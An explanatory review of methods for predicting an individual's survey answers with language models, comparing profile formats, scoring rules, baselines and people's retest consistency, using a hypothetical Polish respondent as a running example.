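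Models without such training can do worse with a long list of answers than with a short one. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 respondents from the World Values Survey, comparing a profile of all 232 available answers with one of only the three whose questions were closest in wording to the target. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 29.8% of the time with the full list and 40.4% with the three answers. DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, was right 43.7% and 46.5% of the time. Only Qwen-2.5-7B did better with the full list, and it did badly with both. These models are now old, and newer ones cope better with long prompts, so a long list may now reduce accuracy less or not at all.

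In a separate test of their complete method, which turns the answers into a story, Du and colleagues built profiles from 0, 58, 116, 174 and 232 randomly drawn answers. Accuracy kept rising as the profiles grew, but most of the improvement came within roughly the first 100 answers.

Irrelevant details can also hurt performance. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which adding names and favourite colours to a persona lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. The tasks had objectively correct answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to opinions. Still, the result is a reason to test a longer profile before assuming that the extra answers are harmless.

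### Halina in four forms

Researchers can write the same nine facts about Halina in very different ways. The first is a list of questions and answers:

> Sex: woman. Age: 61. Country: Poland. Education: secondary school.
> How important is religion in your life? Very important.
> Can most people be trusted? Yes, most people can.
> How would you rate immigration's effect on your country's development? Quite good.
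> Do you agree that men make better political leaders than women? Disagree.
> How much confidence do you have in the government? Not very much.

As first-person statements, the form that Jiang and colleagues use, her profile becomes:

> I am a woman. I am 61 years old. I live in Poland. I finished secondary school. Religion is very important in my life. Most people can be trusted. Immigration has been quite good for my country's development. I disagree that men make better political leaders than women. I do not have very much confidence in the government.

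A short prose value profile describes the outlook behind her answers instead of the answers themselves:

> The respondent has strong religious faith, trusts other people, is open to newcomers, believes that women and men are equally fit to lead, and is sceptical of government.

A backstory presents her answers as part of a life:

> You are a 61-year-old woman and have lived in Poland all your life. After secondary school you raised a family in a small town, where you went to Mass every Sunday. You think most people can be trusted, and that the foreign families who moved to your town have done it some good. You have never thought that men make better leaders than women. You expect little of the government because it has often let you down.

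The first two forms contain almost exactly the same information. The value profile omits the strength of Halina's views and generalises from a few of them. For example, it includes "openness to newcomers", but she said only that immigration had affected Poland's development quite well. The backstory goes further by adding a family, a small town and weekly Mass, none of which appear in her row.

### Lists and statements

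Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, call their version of the list form Questionnaire Modeling. They present each earlier question as a message from a user and the respondent's answer as the model's own reply, so that the model continues a half-finished questionnaire. For respondent i, the probability of an answer u to the target question is

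pᵢ(u) = p(u | {Qⱼ, Aᵢⱼ} for every j ≠ target; Q_target),

where Qⱼ is a question and Aᵢⱼ is the respondent's answer to it. All answers are "yes" or "no", and whichever has the higher probability counts as the prediction. Averaging the probabilities of "yes" over all respondents and subtracting the real share of "yes" gives the model's bias on that question.

The respondents were 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in a voting-advice questionnaire before the 2023 election. Each profile contained 60 answers on political issues such as the retirement age, nuclear power and relations with the EU. The model had to predict each member's answers to seven broader statements, for example that everyone benefits from a free market in the long run. Always predicting the majority answer would be right 61.6% of the time.

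The team also reworded each target question 50 times and measured how much the bias varied between wordings. They did this with no profile, with a profile of random "yes" and "no" answers, and with the real answers. The table shows the results for three sizes of Llama 3.1, all further trained to follow instructions.

| Model size (parameters) | Individual accuracy | Variation with no profile | With random answers | With real answers |
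|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64.1% | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| 70 billion | 83.9% | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| 405 billion | 88.8% | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

The last three columns are standard deviations in percentage points. For the smallest model, random answers reduced the variation in predictions about as much as real ones did, so most of the benefit came from the format, since a series of "yes" and "no" answers shows a model what kind of answer should come next. The largest model benefited much more from real answers than from random ones, and its high accuracy confirms that it was using their content.

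Accuracy varied between questions. The largest model was right 95.0% of the time about the free market but only 67.0% about whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures. On whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks, it was right 88.3% of the time, slightly less than the 88.9% of the time that always predicting "yes" would have been right.

These accuracies are probably higher than a researcher could expect for Halina. Members of parliament belong to parties with published positions, and their views tend to be more consistent across issues than an ordinary voter's. The answers were also binary, which makes them easier to predict than a choice among four or more options.

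The list form is sensitive to the order of the answers. When Haller and colleagues shuffled the 60 answers or removed some of them, the last answer before the target question strongly influenced the prediction. If Halina's lack of confidence in the government always comes last, it may count for more than it should. A researcher can average predictions over several random orders, which requires more calls to the model, or at least avoid ending every profile with the same question.

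First-person statements should be less prone to label copying, because the answers don't all repeat a single word, though none of these experiments tested that directly. Their drawback is that a statement on its own doesn't show where the answer falls on the response scale. "Quite well" means something different when it is the top option than when "very well" is above it. Jiang and colleagues' full set of statements preserves the scale for anyone who has the dataset, but a profile contains only the statement that matches the respondent's answer.

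Fröhling and colleagues used an intermediate format, pairing each answer with a shortened version of the question. GPT-5.1 wrote the short versions under instructions that each had to make sense alone, fit the answer options, and differ from other questions in the same battery by only two or three words. The team then checked them by hand. Shortening the questions removes interviewer instructions and other padding but keeps the answer. They describe earlier comparisons of which format predicts best as having few consistent findings.

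### Prose value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues treat a value profile as a form of compression. One language model, the encoder, is given some of a person's answers and generates the profile, a list of values that might explain them. A second, the decoder, is given only that list and assigns probabilities to the person's answers to other questions. If the decoder does nearly as well with the list as with the original answers, the list has kept most of the information that helps predict the other answers.

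They tested this on six datasets, four of which were large enough for firm conclusions. One was a wave of Pew data from OpinionQA, and the others covered hate speech, toxic conversations and moral judgments. They randomly split each person's answers into one part for the encoder and one for testing. They trained only the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter model, using half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

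They then measured how much a profile R helps by comparing two decoders, one trained with R and one trained without any information about the person. The usable information is the drop in the average prediction error,

I(R) = E[−log p(answer | question)] − E[−log p(answer | question, R)],

where E means the average over the test answers and the logarithm is natural. The error is small when the decoder gives the real answer a high probability. Unlike accuracy, this measure distinguishes a decoder that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 from one that gives it 0.4. It also depends on the decoder, so it shows what this particular model can extract and not everything the profile contains.

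With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the encoder, value profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the original answers on all four large datasets.

| What the decoder receives | Individual accuracy | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 52.0% | 0 |
| Sex | 52.1% | 0.002 |
| Political ideology | 59.2% | 0.091 |
| All demographic columns | 61.0% | 0.128 |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 0.117 |
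| Up to 32 of the person's answers | 62.3% | 0.158 |
| Value profile and all demographic columns | 62.4% | 0.158 |

The profile kept 74% of the information in the answers (0.117 out of 0.158). This figure may be a slight overstatement, because the encoder could read all the answers set aside for it, up to 75 for a person who answered the whole survey, while the decoder that worked from answers read at most 32.

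Of the five datasets with demographic information, Pew's survey was the only one in which demographics did better than the value profile. As the second and third rows show, this is because the demographic columns include political ideology and party, which are close to opinions themselves, and the survey was largely political. Sex, race, income and education each contributed less than 0.005. If the researcher counted ideology and party as value answers, demographics would no longer do better than the value profile.

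In a further experiment, the team replaced the individual profiles with eight shared ones and assigned each person to one of them. On Pew's data, the shared profiles kept 77% of the usable information, slightly more than the individual profiles did. They also sorted people largely by ideology, even though the encoder had not been given the ideology column. So for a political survey, much of what a paragraph of values conveys may be roughly where somebody stands between left and right. On hate speech, the shared profiles kept only 46%, compared with 76% for individual ones, so the personal detail was useful there.

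The quality of a profile depends heavily on the encoder, the model that writes it. Profiles written by a 9-billion-parameter model kept only 43% of the information in Pew's answers. On toxic conversations, predictions were worse with profiles from either of the two smaller encoders than with no profile. The encoder's instructions also allowed it to speculate as long as it was exhaustive, which encourages guesses that the answers don't support.

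Prose has the advantage that people can read and correct it. To check that the text drives the predictions, Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two value profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities and asked it to match them. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on Pew's data and at least 80% on every other dataset. The profiles evidently change the predictions in sensible ways, at least as judged by another language model. The team didn't ask the people described whether they recognised themselves in the profiles.

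### Backstories

The argument for backstories is that 232 answers may be easier for a model to use if they form a coherent account of a person. Du and colleagues had a model group each respondent's answers by theme and rewrite them as a continuous second-person story, with instructions to preserve every answer. They then used three prompts to generate predictions with explanations from the story, one focusing on beliefs and reasoning, one on emotions and one on habits of behaviour. A final prompt combined the results.

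The complete method beat both alternatives on all four models. DeepSeek-V3 was right 50.4% of the time with the complete method, compared with 46.5% when it saw the three most similar answers and 43.7% when it saw the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 45.2%, 40.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

But the story contributes less than those numbers suggest. The team also tested the method with parts removed and reported the average gap between predicted and real answers. Random guessing gave a gap of about 0.51.

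| Version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.271 | 0.244 |
| Original answers in place of the story | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.256 |
| Story without the three extra prompts | 0.352 | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.321 |

Replacing the story with the original answers worsened the results only slightly, and hardly at all for Llama. Removing the three extra prompts worsened them more on every model. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of 0.304 with just the three most similar answers, which is smaller than its gap of 0.321 with a story containing all 232. The two experiments weren't identical, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have come from making the model consider each question several times, which could also be done with a plain list.

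Stories, unlike lists, can also add facts that the respondent never gave. Halina's backstory above says that she went to Mass every Sunday. If attendance at religious services is among the held-out questions, the story gives the model an answer to it, which may be wrong. The phrase "all your life" causes the same problem, since the World Values Survey asks whether people are immigrants. Du and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can introduce invented or distorted details. Researchers can reduce the problem by having a second model list every factual claim in the story, then deleting those with no matching answer in the row.

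Abels and colleagues (2026) also use personas made from values, but they calibrate the personas to match populations rather than individuals, so their work doesn't directly show which form would best predict Halina's own answer.

### What each choice costs

| Form | Words for Halina's profile | Ease of reading | Detail lost or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer list | 57 | Tedious once there are hundreds of answers | Keeps every answer, but order affects predictions |
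| First-person statements | 57 | Easy for a short profile | Omits the other options on the scale |
| Prose value profile | 24 | Easy, and a person can edit it | Loses degrees and exceptions, may add guesses |
| Backstory | 84 | Easy, but hard to check against the row | Blurs exact answers and invents events |

The list seems the best choice for predicting a particular person's answers. It adds nothing that the respondent didn't say, and in Sorensen and colleagues' tests the original answers did better than the profiles written from them. Its main drawback is length, since 232 answers at about 15 words per question and answer come to roughly 3,500 words for each respondent.

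Choosing answers separately for each target question makes each prompt shorter but requires a separate prompt for every target. Each of Jiang and colleagues' splits holds out 39 questions, and 39 profiles of five answers total about 2,900 words, only modestly fewer than a single full profile. The full profile can be used to predict all 39 answers in one prompt, though the model's earlier predictions may then influence its later ones. Selecting answers is worthwhile mainly when the model handles long lists badly or when most of the respondent's answers are unrelated to the target.

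A prose profile makes more sense when somebody has to inspect the result, such as a user who wants to correct what a personalised assistant has inferred. It also avoids sending a person's exact answers to the model that makes the predictions, although the encoder still has to read them. On Pew's data, the profiles lost about a quarter of the usable information. The loss may be larger for someone like Halina, whose devout faith and favourable view of immigration don't follow the usual pattern. Preserving such combinations is the main reason to start from a real respondent's answers, and a summary can lose them.

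## Scoring predictions and choosing baselines

Whatever form the profile takes, the model returns either one answer or a probability for each option. Researchers can score these outputs in several ways, each of which can make a model look better or worse than it is. They also need a baseline to compare the score with, because an accuracy of 63% is unimpressive if a much simpler method reaches 65% on the same questions.

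### Scoring Halina's held-out answer

Halina disagreed that employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Suppose a researcher codes "agree" as 1, "neither" as 2 and "disagree" as 3, and three hypothetical models predict her answer.

| Model | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Correct? | Absolute error | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "agree" | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | No | 2 | 0.916 | 0.585 |
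| Leans towards "disagree" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes | 0 | 0.916 | 0.540 |
| Almost certain of "agree" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | 2 | 4.605 | 1.941 |

Individual accuracy checks only whether the most probable option is the real answer. Both leaning models gave Halina's real answer a probability of 0.40, but only one counts as correct. On long scales, predicting 7 for somebody who chose 8 is scored the same as predicting 1. Accuracy can also be high without any knowledge of individuals if nearly everybody gives the same answer.

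Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and real answers in scale points. If a model predicts "agree" for Halina, the distance is |1 − 3| = 2. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, but it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, and it doesn't work for unordered options such as political parties. It also rewards cautious predictions. Suppose 40% of people choose 1 on a five-point scale, 20% choose 3 and 40% choose 5. Always predicting 3 gives an average error of 1.6, compared with 2.0 for always predicting 1, even though 3 is right half as often.

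A model can also have a poor average error and still distinguish between people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the 1,052 simulated Americans mentioned in the first section, and its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. When the model saw only demographics, its average error on five personality traits, each scored from 1 to 5, was 0.65, the same as the error from predicting the sample average for everyone. But its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real traits, so it ranked people fairly well but got the levels wrong.

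Log-loss, the prediction error that Sorensen and colleagues averaged, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the real answer. It is −ln 0.40 = 0.916 for the two leaning models and −ln 0.01 = 4.605 for the overconfident one. Log-loss suits a task where confident errors are harmful. But a single probability of 0 for an answer somebody gave makes the whole average infinite. This can easily happen, because Chen and colleagues, for example, assign 0 to any option that a model leaves out of its reply. Researchers can set a minimum probability, but their choice of minimum affects the result. A real answer that was assigned 0 would have a log-loss of 6.9 with a minimum of 0.001 and 11.5 with a minimum of 0.00001.

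The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, counting the real answer as 1 and the others as 0. For the model that leans towards "agree", it is

(0.45 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² + (0.40 − 1)² = 0.585.

The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so a single bad prediction has a limited effect on the average. But it barely distinguishes between giving the respondent's actual answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it 0.0001. Like log-loss, it is a proper score, meaning a model gets the best expected result by reporting the probabilities it actually has. Accuracy and absolute error lack this property.

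Neither log-loss nor the Brier score depends on the order of the options. If the model that leans towards "agree" swapped its probabilities for "agree" and "neither", both scores would stay the same, although "neither" is closer to Halina's answer. The swap would reduce the earth-mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance used with WorldValuesBench. For one person, this is the average number of steps between each option and the real answer, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It would fall from 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.05 to 0.15 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.75.

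These three measures need probabilities, which can be hard to get. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read them directly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reads the probabilities of the digits that label the options, and reports that these digits received more than 99% of the total probability on average. With a closed model, the researcher usually has to ask the model to write out the probabilities, and small models of either kind often fail to produce a usable list. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for probabilities on General Social Survey questions, 57% of its replies were unusable. Its accuracy was 51% among the usable replies, but 22% if every unusable reply counted as an error. Researchers should therefore publish each score with the share of replies it covers.

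### Six baselines and the data they need

A baseline is a simple method for predicting the same held-out answers as the model. The six baselines below use different information, and a model that outperforms one may still do worse than another.

Random choice picks each option with equal probability, so it is right a third of the time on a question with three options. The most-common-answer baseline predicts the answer other respondents gave most often. It uses no information about the individual, yet it is often hard to beat.

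The demographic lookup narrows this to people who share the respondent's demographics. In a group as small as four people, the most common answer is mostly luck. Chen and colleagues' lookup for the World Values Survey therefore starts with people who share the respondent's country, education and age group. If it finds fewer than 20, it uses everyone from the country, and if there are still too few, it uses the whole sample. For Halina, it would first look for Poles in her age group with a secondary education.

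Regression on demographics gives each attribute its own weight for each option, so it can combine data from women, Poles and people over 60 even if few respondents belong to all three groups. On Chen and colleagues' General Social Survey questions, a logistic regression reached 62.2%, compared with 58.9% for the lookup and 58.3% for a random forest, a more flexible method. A model that narrowly beats the lookup may therefore still do no better than a regression on demographics.

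The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the respondent who shares the most profile answers with Halina and copies that person's answer to the held-out question. A common variant takes a vote among several of the best matches. Both versions use only patterns of agreement between respondents and have no access to what the questions mean.

The last baseline copies the respondent's own answer to the most similarly worded question. For the jobs question, Halina's closest match would be the one about immigration's effect on development, but her answer to that, "quite well", is not an option on the jobs question. Copying can fail even when the scales match, because somebody who agrees that they would trust automated cars will probably not agree that they would be suspicious of them. One solution is to combine each question with each possible answer in a sentence, then choose the answer whose sentence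 is closest in meaning to one the respondent has already endorsed.

| Method | Data on the test respondent | Data on other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | None |
| Commonest answer | None | Answers to the held-out question |
| Demographic lookup | Demographics | Demographics and answers to the held-out question |
| Regression on demographics | Demographics | Demographics and answers to the held-out question |
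| Nearest neighbours | Profile answers | Answers to the profile questions and the held-out question |
| Copying the most similar question | Profile answers | None |
| Language model with no survey training | Profile | None, apart from whatever its training text contained |

Like the choice of profile questions, a baseline can't use data from the test group, so Chen and colleagues fit their baselines on half the respondents and test them on the other half. To check whether a gap between model and baseline could be due to chance, they redraw the test answers at random 500 times and recalculate the gap each time. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, they treat the gap as a tie. When each person contributes many answers, redrawing people with all their answers is safer than redrawing single answers, because one person's answers are related.

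### GPT-4o against the IndieValueCatalog baselines

Using IndieValueCatalog, Jiang and colleagues scored GPT-4o and several baselines on the same 800 people, with both the merged "polar" statements and the finer "refined" ones.

| Method | Polar accuracy | Refined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.37% | 27.87% |
| Commonest answer overall | 64.95% | 48.70% |
| Best match among 1,600 people | 65.65% | 47.55% |
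| Vote among the best matches, from 1,600 people | 70.39% | 54.36% |
| Best match among about 92,000 people | 69.83% | 53.51% |
| Vote among the 24 best matches, from about 92,000 people | 73.73% | 59.47% |
| GPT-4o with no profile | 54.79% | 33.06% |
| GPT-4o with 200 statements | 63.46% | 35.59% |

How good GPT-4o looks on the polar statements depends on the baseline. It beats random choice by 18 points, and the profile adds almost nine points to its accuracy. But always predicting the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, does 1.5 points better than GPT-4o, and a vote among similar respondents does 10 points better. On the refined statements, GPT-4o is 13 points behind the most common answer. None of the other nine models tested without training beat the most common answer on the polar statements either, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close at 64.66%.

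GPT-4o's main weakness here may be in predicting how people in general answer. Without a profile, it scores about 10 points lower than always guessing the most common answer, and the profile has to make up that gap before the model can match the baseline. A person's answers may well have improved its predictions about that person, even though its total stayed below the baseline.

Drawing nearest neighbours from 92,000 people instead of 1,600 raises the polar score of their vote by more than three points, because a larger pool contains closer matches. A vote is also better than a single match, since even a very similar person will have some unusual opinions. Jiang and colleagues chose 24 matches after comparing results for 1 to 35. This gives the baseline a slight advantage, but the choice hardly matters, since accuracy was already 73.45% with 10 matches and never rose above 73.85%.

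The comparison favors the statistical baselines, however, because they have what Jiang and colleagues call "oracle access" to other people's data, including their answers to the questions being predicted. GPT-4o saw only 200 statements from one person. Even the rule of predicting the most common answer depends on interviews with tens of thousands of people. When Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on other respondents' answers, it scored 74.74%, slightly better than the best voting baseline.

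Whether this unfairness matters depends on the task. If a researcher wants to predict Halina's answer to a question she skipped, everyone else's answers are available, and a model that can't beat nearest neighbours is of little use. If nobody has ever answered the question, the only baselines left are random choice and copying. Some cases fall in between, such as a question from an earlier survey. Park and colleagues predicted their participants' answers from the most common answers in the public 2022 General Social Survey and were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that the surveys shared. The most common answers in their own sample were right 59.3% of the time on the full set of 150.

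GPT-4o's score also dates from 2024. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, when given people's other survey answers, was right 69.3% of the time, 10 points better than always predicting the most common answer. A statistical model made of many decision trees, trained on other participants' answers to the target questions, reached 72.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Jiang and colleagues' because the survey and sample differ, and American questions may be easier for a language model than worldwide ones. Even so, a current model can evidently beat the most-common-answer baseline without training for the task, although a conventional statistical method still does better with the same kind of survey data.

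### Do models infer, or match similar wording?

A language model might score well by copying answers between similar questions, like the program in the earlier example of the two trust questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites work by Arnulf and colleagues in which similarity in the questions' wording explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.

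Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested three recent models against a baseline that compares question-and-answer sentences. They used one survey in which 500 respondents answered 22 questions about automated cars, and another in which 426 respondents answered 21 questions about light electric vehicles. For each person, they put the questions in random order, showed the model about 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers, and had it predict the rest.

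They scored the predictions with weighted kappa, which compares the squared distances between predicted and real answers with the distances expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance) / (average squared distance expected by chance).

The chance figure comes from pairing the predicted and real answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In a check on 100 respondents with half the answers known, the three models scored between 0.54 and 0.62. When the team told the models to contradict the earlier answers, the scores fell to between −0.33 and −0.45. The better of two versions of the baseline scored 0.41 on automated cars and 0.38 on light electric vehicles, also with half the answers known.

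On the survey about automated cars, all three models beat the baseline however many answers they saw. On the survey about light electric vehicles, Gemini 3.7 Flash was ahead with 50% and 80% of the answers known, GPT-5.6 Luna only with 50%, and Mistral 4 Small never by a statistically significant margin. With 20% known, which is about four answers, no model had a clear advantage on that survey. Increasing the share of known answers from 20% to 50% improved every model on both surveys, but a further increase to 80% significantly improved only Gemini's predictions on light electric vehicles.

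The team suggests that models fall back on general similarity of meaning when they have few answers and the topic is unfamiliar. The data from the automated-car survey are public and may have been in the models' training text, whereas the other survey's data are not online. The team's explanation fits the results, but equal scores don't prove that two methods work the same way, since they could be right about different people. Four answers may also contain too little information for any method to do well. A baseline trained on other respondents' answers would have shown how much could be predicted from four answers, but the experiment didn't include one.

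Every question in these surveys also concerned a single product, which probably makes similarity of wording unusually helpful. In 2025, Ma and Powell ran a more varied test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on subjects ranging from climate to guns. GPT-4o predicted each answer from three or eight of the same person's other answers. In one condition, these were the answers to the statements worded most like the target statement. In the other, Ma and Powell excluded statements with a cosine similarity to the target above 0.20 and chose those whose answers correlated most strongly with the target's. They also trained random forests on the same selections to estimate how well the target answers could be predicted from them.

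| Profile answers | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell about three points without the similar statements. The forests' accuracy fell three or four, so most of GPT-4o's drop probably came from weaker evidence in the dissimilar answers, not from a failure to use it. Ma and Powell give chance as 29.4%, well below all of these scores. They don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which would be harder to beat, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's accuracy came from knowledge of the individual.

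Ma and Powell give most weight to the targets that the forests predicted better from dissimilar answers than from similar ones, which numbered 24 with three profile answers and 14 with eight. A model that only matched wording should do worse with dissimilar answers even on these targets. GPT-4o did slightly better with them, scoring 42.0% against 41.2% with three profile answers and 42.2% against 40.8% with eight. The forests gained more, about three points each time, which suggests that GPT-4o relied partly on wording, though choosing the targets by the forests' results also favours the forests.

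Another experiment by Ma and Powell offers stronger evidence. They gave GPT-4o one statement with each of its five possible answers in turn, had it predict the answer to another statement, and repeated this for every pair. They then used the predictions to calculate how strongly GPT-4o linked the two statements in each pair. These estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the real associations among people across 2,016 pairs, and 0.77 among pairs with dissimilar wording. So GPT-4o had learned that people who want action on climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society, although the two statements are about different subjects. But it exaggerated these links. Most of its estimated correlations were close to 1 or −1, while those among people ranged from −0.65 to 0.76.

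The two studies make it unlikely that models succeed purely by matching wording, but models may still fall back on it. The copying baseline takes little compute and needs no data from other respondents, so there is little reason to omit it.

### People's own consistency as a ceiling

No method should be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Some misread a question or have no firm opinion, and others change their minds. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions again. Park and colleagues did so after two weeks and found that participants repeated their General Social Survey answers 79.5% of the time.

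One way to use this figure is to divide the model's accuracy by it, which gives a normalised accuracy. A value of 1 means that the model predicts people as well as their own earlier answers do. But normalised accuracy can make weak results look impressive, because even a trivial baseline gets a high value. A better measure is the share of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling that the model closes:

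share closed = (model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Suppose the baseline is right 60% of the time, the model is right 65% of the time, and people repeat 85% of their answers. The model's normalised accuracy is 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76, but the baseline's is already 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. The model has closed only (0.65 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.20, or a fifth, of the gap between the baseline and the 85% limit.

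Park and colleagues report accuracy alongside the retest figure. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their results, using the most common answer as the baseline. The interviews were two-hour conversations about participants' lives.

| Method | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
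| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% | 0.91 | 66% |
| Opus 5.5 with survey answers and an interview | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

A model can score higher than the retest figure. Suppose Halina would say "disagree" on 90% of occasions and "agree" on the other 10%, at random. Two of her answers would match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicted "disagree" would be right 90% of the time, because its prediction doesn't vary randomly as her answers do. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, 79.5% retest agreement would mean that people gave their usual answer about 88% of the time. With 88% as the ceiling, Opus 5.5 with surveys and interviews would have closed 46% of the gap instead of 67%.

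The interval between the two surveys also matters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* uses one survey with a ten-day interval and another with a two-year interval. It notes that retests understate how reliably people answer at any one time, because they include real changes of opinion. A very short interval can overstate reliability, because people may remember and repeat their earlier answers. A model that appears to reach a ceiling measured after two years might fall well short of one measured after ten days.

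For correlations, Park and colleagues correct for inconsistency directly. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of people × reliability of model).

People's reliability is the correlation between their two sets of answers, and the model's is the correlation between two runs. On questions with ordered answers, correcting for both raised the correlation for Opus 5.5, given surveys and interviews, from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how closely the model's predictions follow people's stable opinions, but the correction doesn't make its predictions of their actual answers more accurate.

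All of these adjustments require the same people to answer the same questions twice. The World Values Survey interviews new people in each wave, so it doesn't show how often someone like Halina would repeat an answer. The 73.73% from the vote among similar respondents could be close to the limit or well below it.

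## Demographics compared with prior answers as predictors

How close a model comes to people's own consistency depends partly on the information it is given about them. Demographics are easy to collect and appear in almost every survey, whereas collecting many prior answers requires a long questionnaire. Several teams have measured how much the extra answers improve accuracy, with conflicting results.

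### Four inputs for the same test

A fair comparison uses the same model, people and held-out questions, and changes only the input. For Halina, the first input is only the question about scarce jobs. The second adds her sex, age, country and education. The third replaces those with her answers about religion, trust, immigration, political leaders and the government. The fourth includes all nine facts.

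The first input is necessary because a model already knows something about how people in general answer. The gain from any other input is its accuracy minus the accuracy with nothing. The fourth input is necessary because demographics and prior answers partly convey the same information. Somebody who knows that Halina is devout can already guess that she isn't 20. A rough measure of this is

overlap = gain from demographics + gain from prior answers − gain from both.

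The overlap would be about zero if demographics and prior answers carried entirely separate information, and would equal the smaller of the two gains if either made the other redundant. The overlap is only a rough measure, because each extra point of accuracy is harder to gain than the last.

Hwang and colleagues ran all four inputs in 2023, using the Pew answers in OpinionQA and text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete version of GPT-3. They first measured how much people with identical demographics agree, using Cohen's kappa, which works like the weighted kappa in the previous section but counts only exact matches. If two people give the same answer to 70% of questions and chance would produce 40%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Pairs with the same demographics typically scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so they still disagreed a lot. Without a comparison with pairs of different demographics,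 it is unclear how much of their agreement came from the shared demographics, since two strangers also agree on questions that nearly everybody answers the same way.

The team sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics. A fifth of a person's answers on the topic, up to 16, could go into the profile, and the rest were used for testing. The model was right 43% of the time with no information about the person, 47% with demographics, party and ideology, and 52% with the eight opinions worded most like the target question. With all of this information, it was right 54% of the time. On this data, prior answers improved accuracy by 9 points, about twice the 4 points from demographics, party and ideology. Together they added 11 points, 2 fewer than the sum of their separate gains, so the two kinds of information overlapped somewhat.

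### GPT-4o and the strength of people's views

Jiang and colleagues got a less clear result from the World Values Survey. Their demographic input was unusually detailed, with 31 facts that included country, religious denomination, social class, the language spoken at home and whether the family had saved money in the past year. They tested GPT-4o on the polar statements, which record only the side a person takes, and the refined ones, which also record how strongly the person takes it.

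| GPT-4o's input | Polar accuracy | Refined accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.79% | 33.06% | 43.93% |
| Demographics | 60.31% | 40.69% | 50.50% |
| 200 value statements | 63.46% | 35.59% | 49.52% |

On the polar statements, the 31 demographic facts predicted answers about as accurately as 50 value statements, which gave an accuracy of 60.59%. With 200 value statements, GPT-4o's accuracy was three points higher. Adding the demographics to the value statements raised accuracy slightly each time, but the gains were not statistically significant. From this, the paper concludes that demographic information alone can't approximate a person's values, and it warns against relying on it.

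With the refined statements, demographics beat 200 value statements by five points, the reverse of the polar result. Demographics also do better when the two versions are averaged. The paper calls demographics alone the best-performing GPT-4o configuration when it compares GPT-4o with a trained model, but it bases its headline claim on the polar results.

The results support only part of the claim. Demographics didn't give GPT-4o a precise picture of anyone, since even the better refined score, 40.69%, is eight points below what a researcher would get by always predicting the most common answer. But a person's own answers were a better guide for the model than demographics only when it had to say which side somebody was on. When it had to tell "not very much" confidence in the government from "none at all", it did better with Halina's age and country than with 200 of her opinions.

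Dividing refined accuracy by polar accuracy gives an estimate of how often GPT-4o picked the right strength when it had picked the right side, assuming it picked the right side equally often in both versions. The result is 60% with no information about the respondent, 67% with demographics and 56% with value statements, compared with 61% for random choice. The value statements therefore seem to have helped GPT-4o pick the right side but made it slightly worse at picking the right strength. This may be because people in some countries choose the strongest options more readily than people in others. The demographic input names the country, but the model has to infer it from the value statements.

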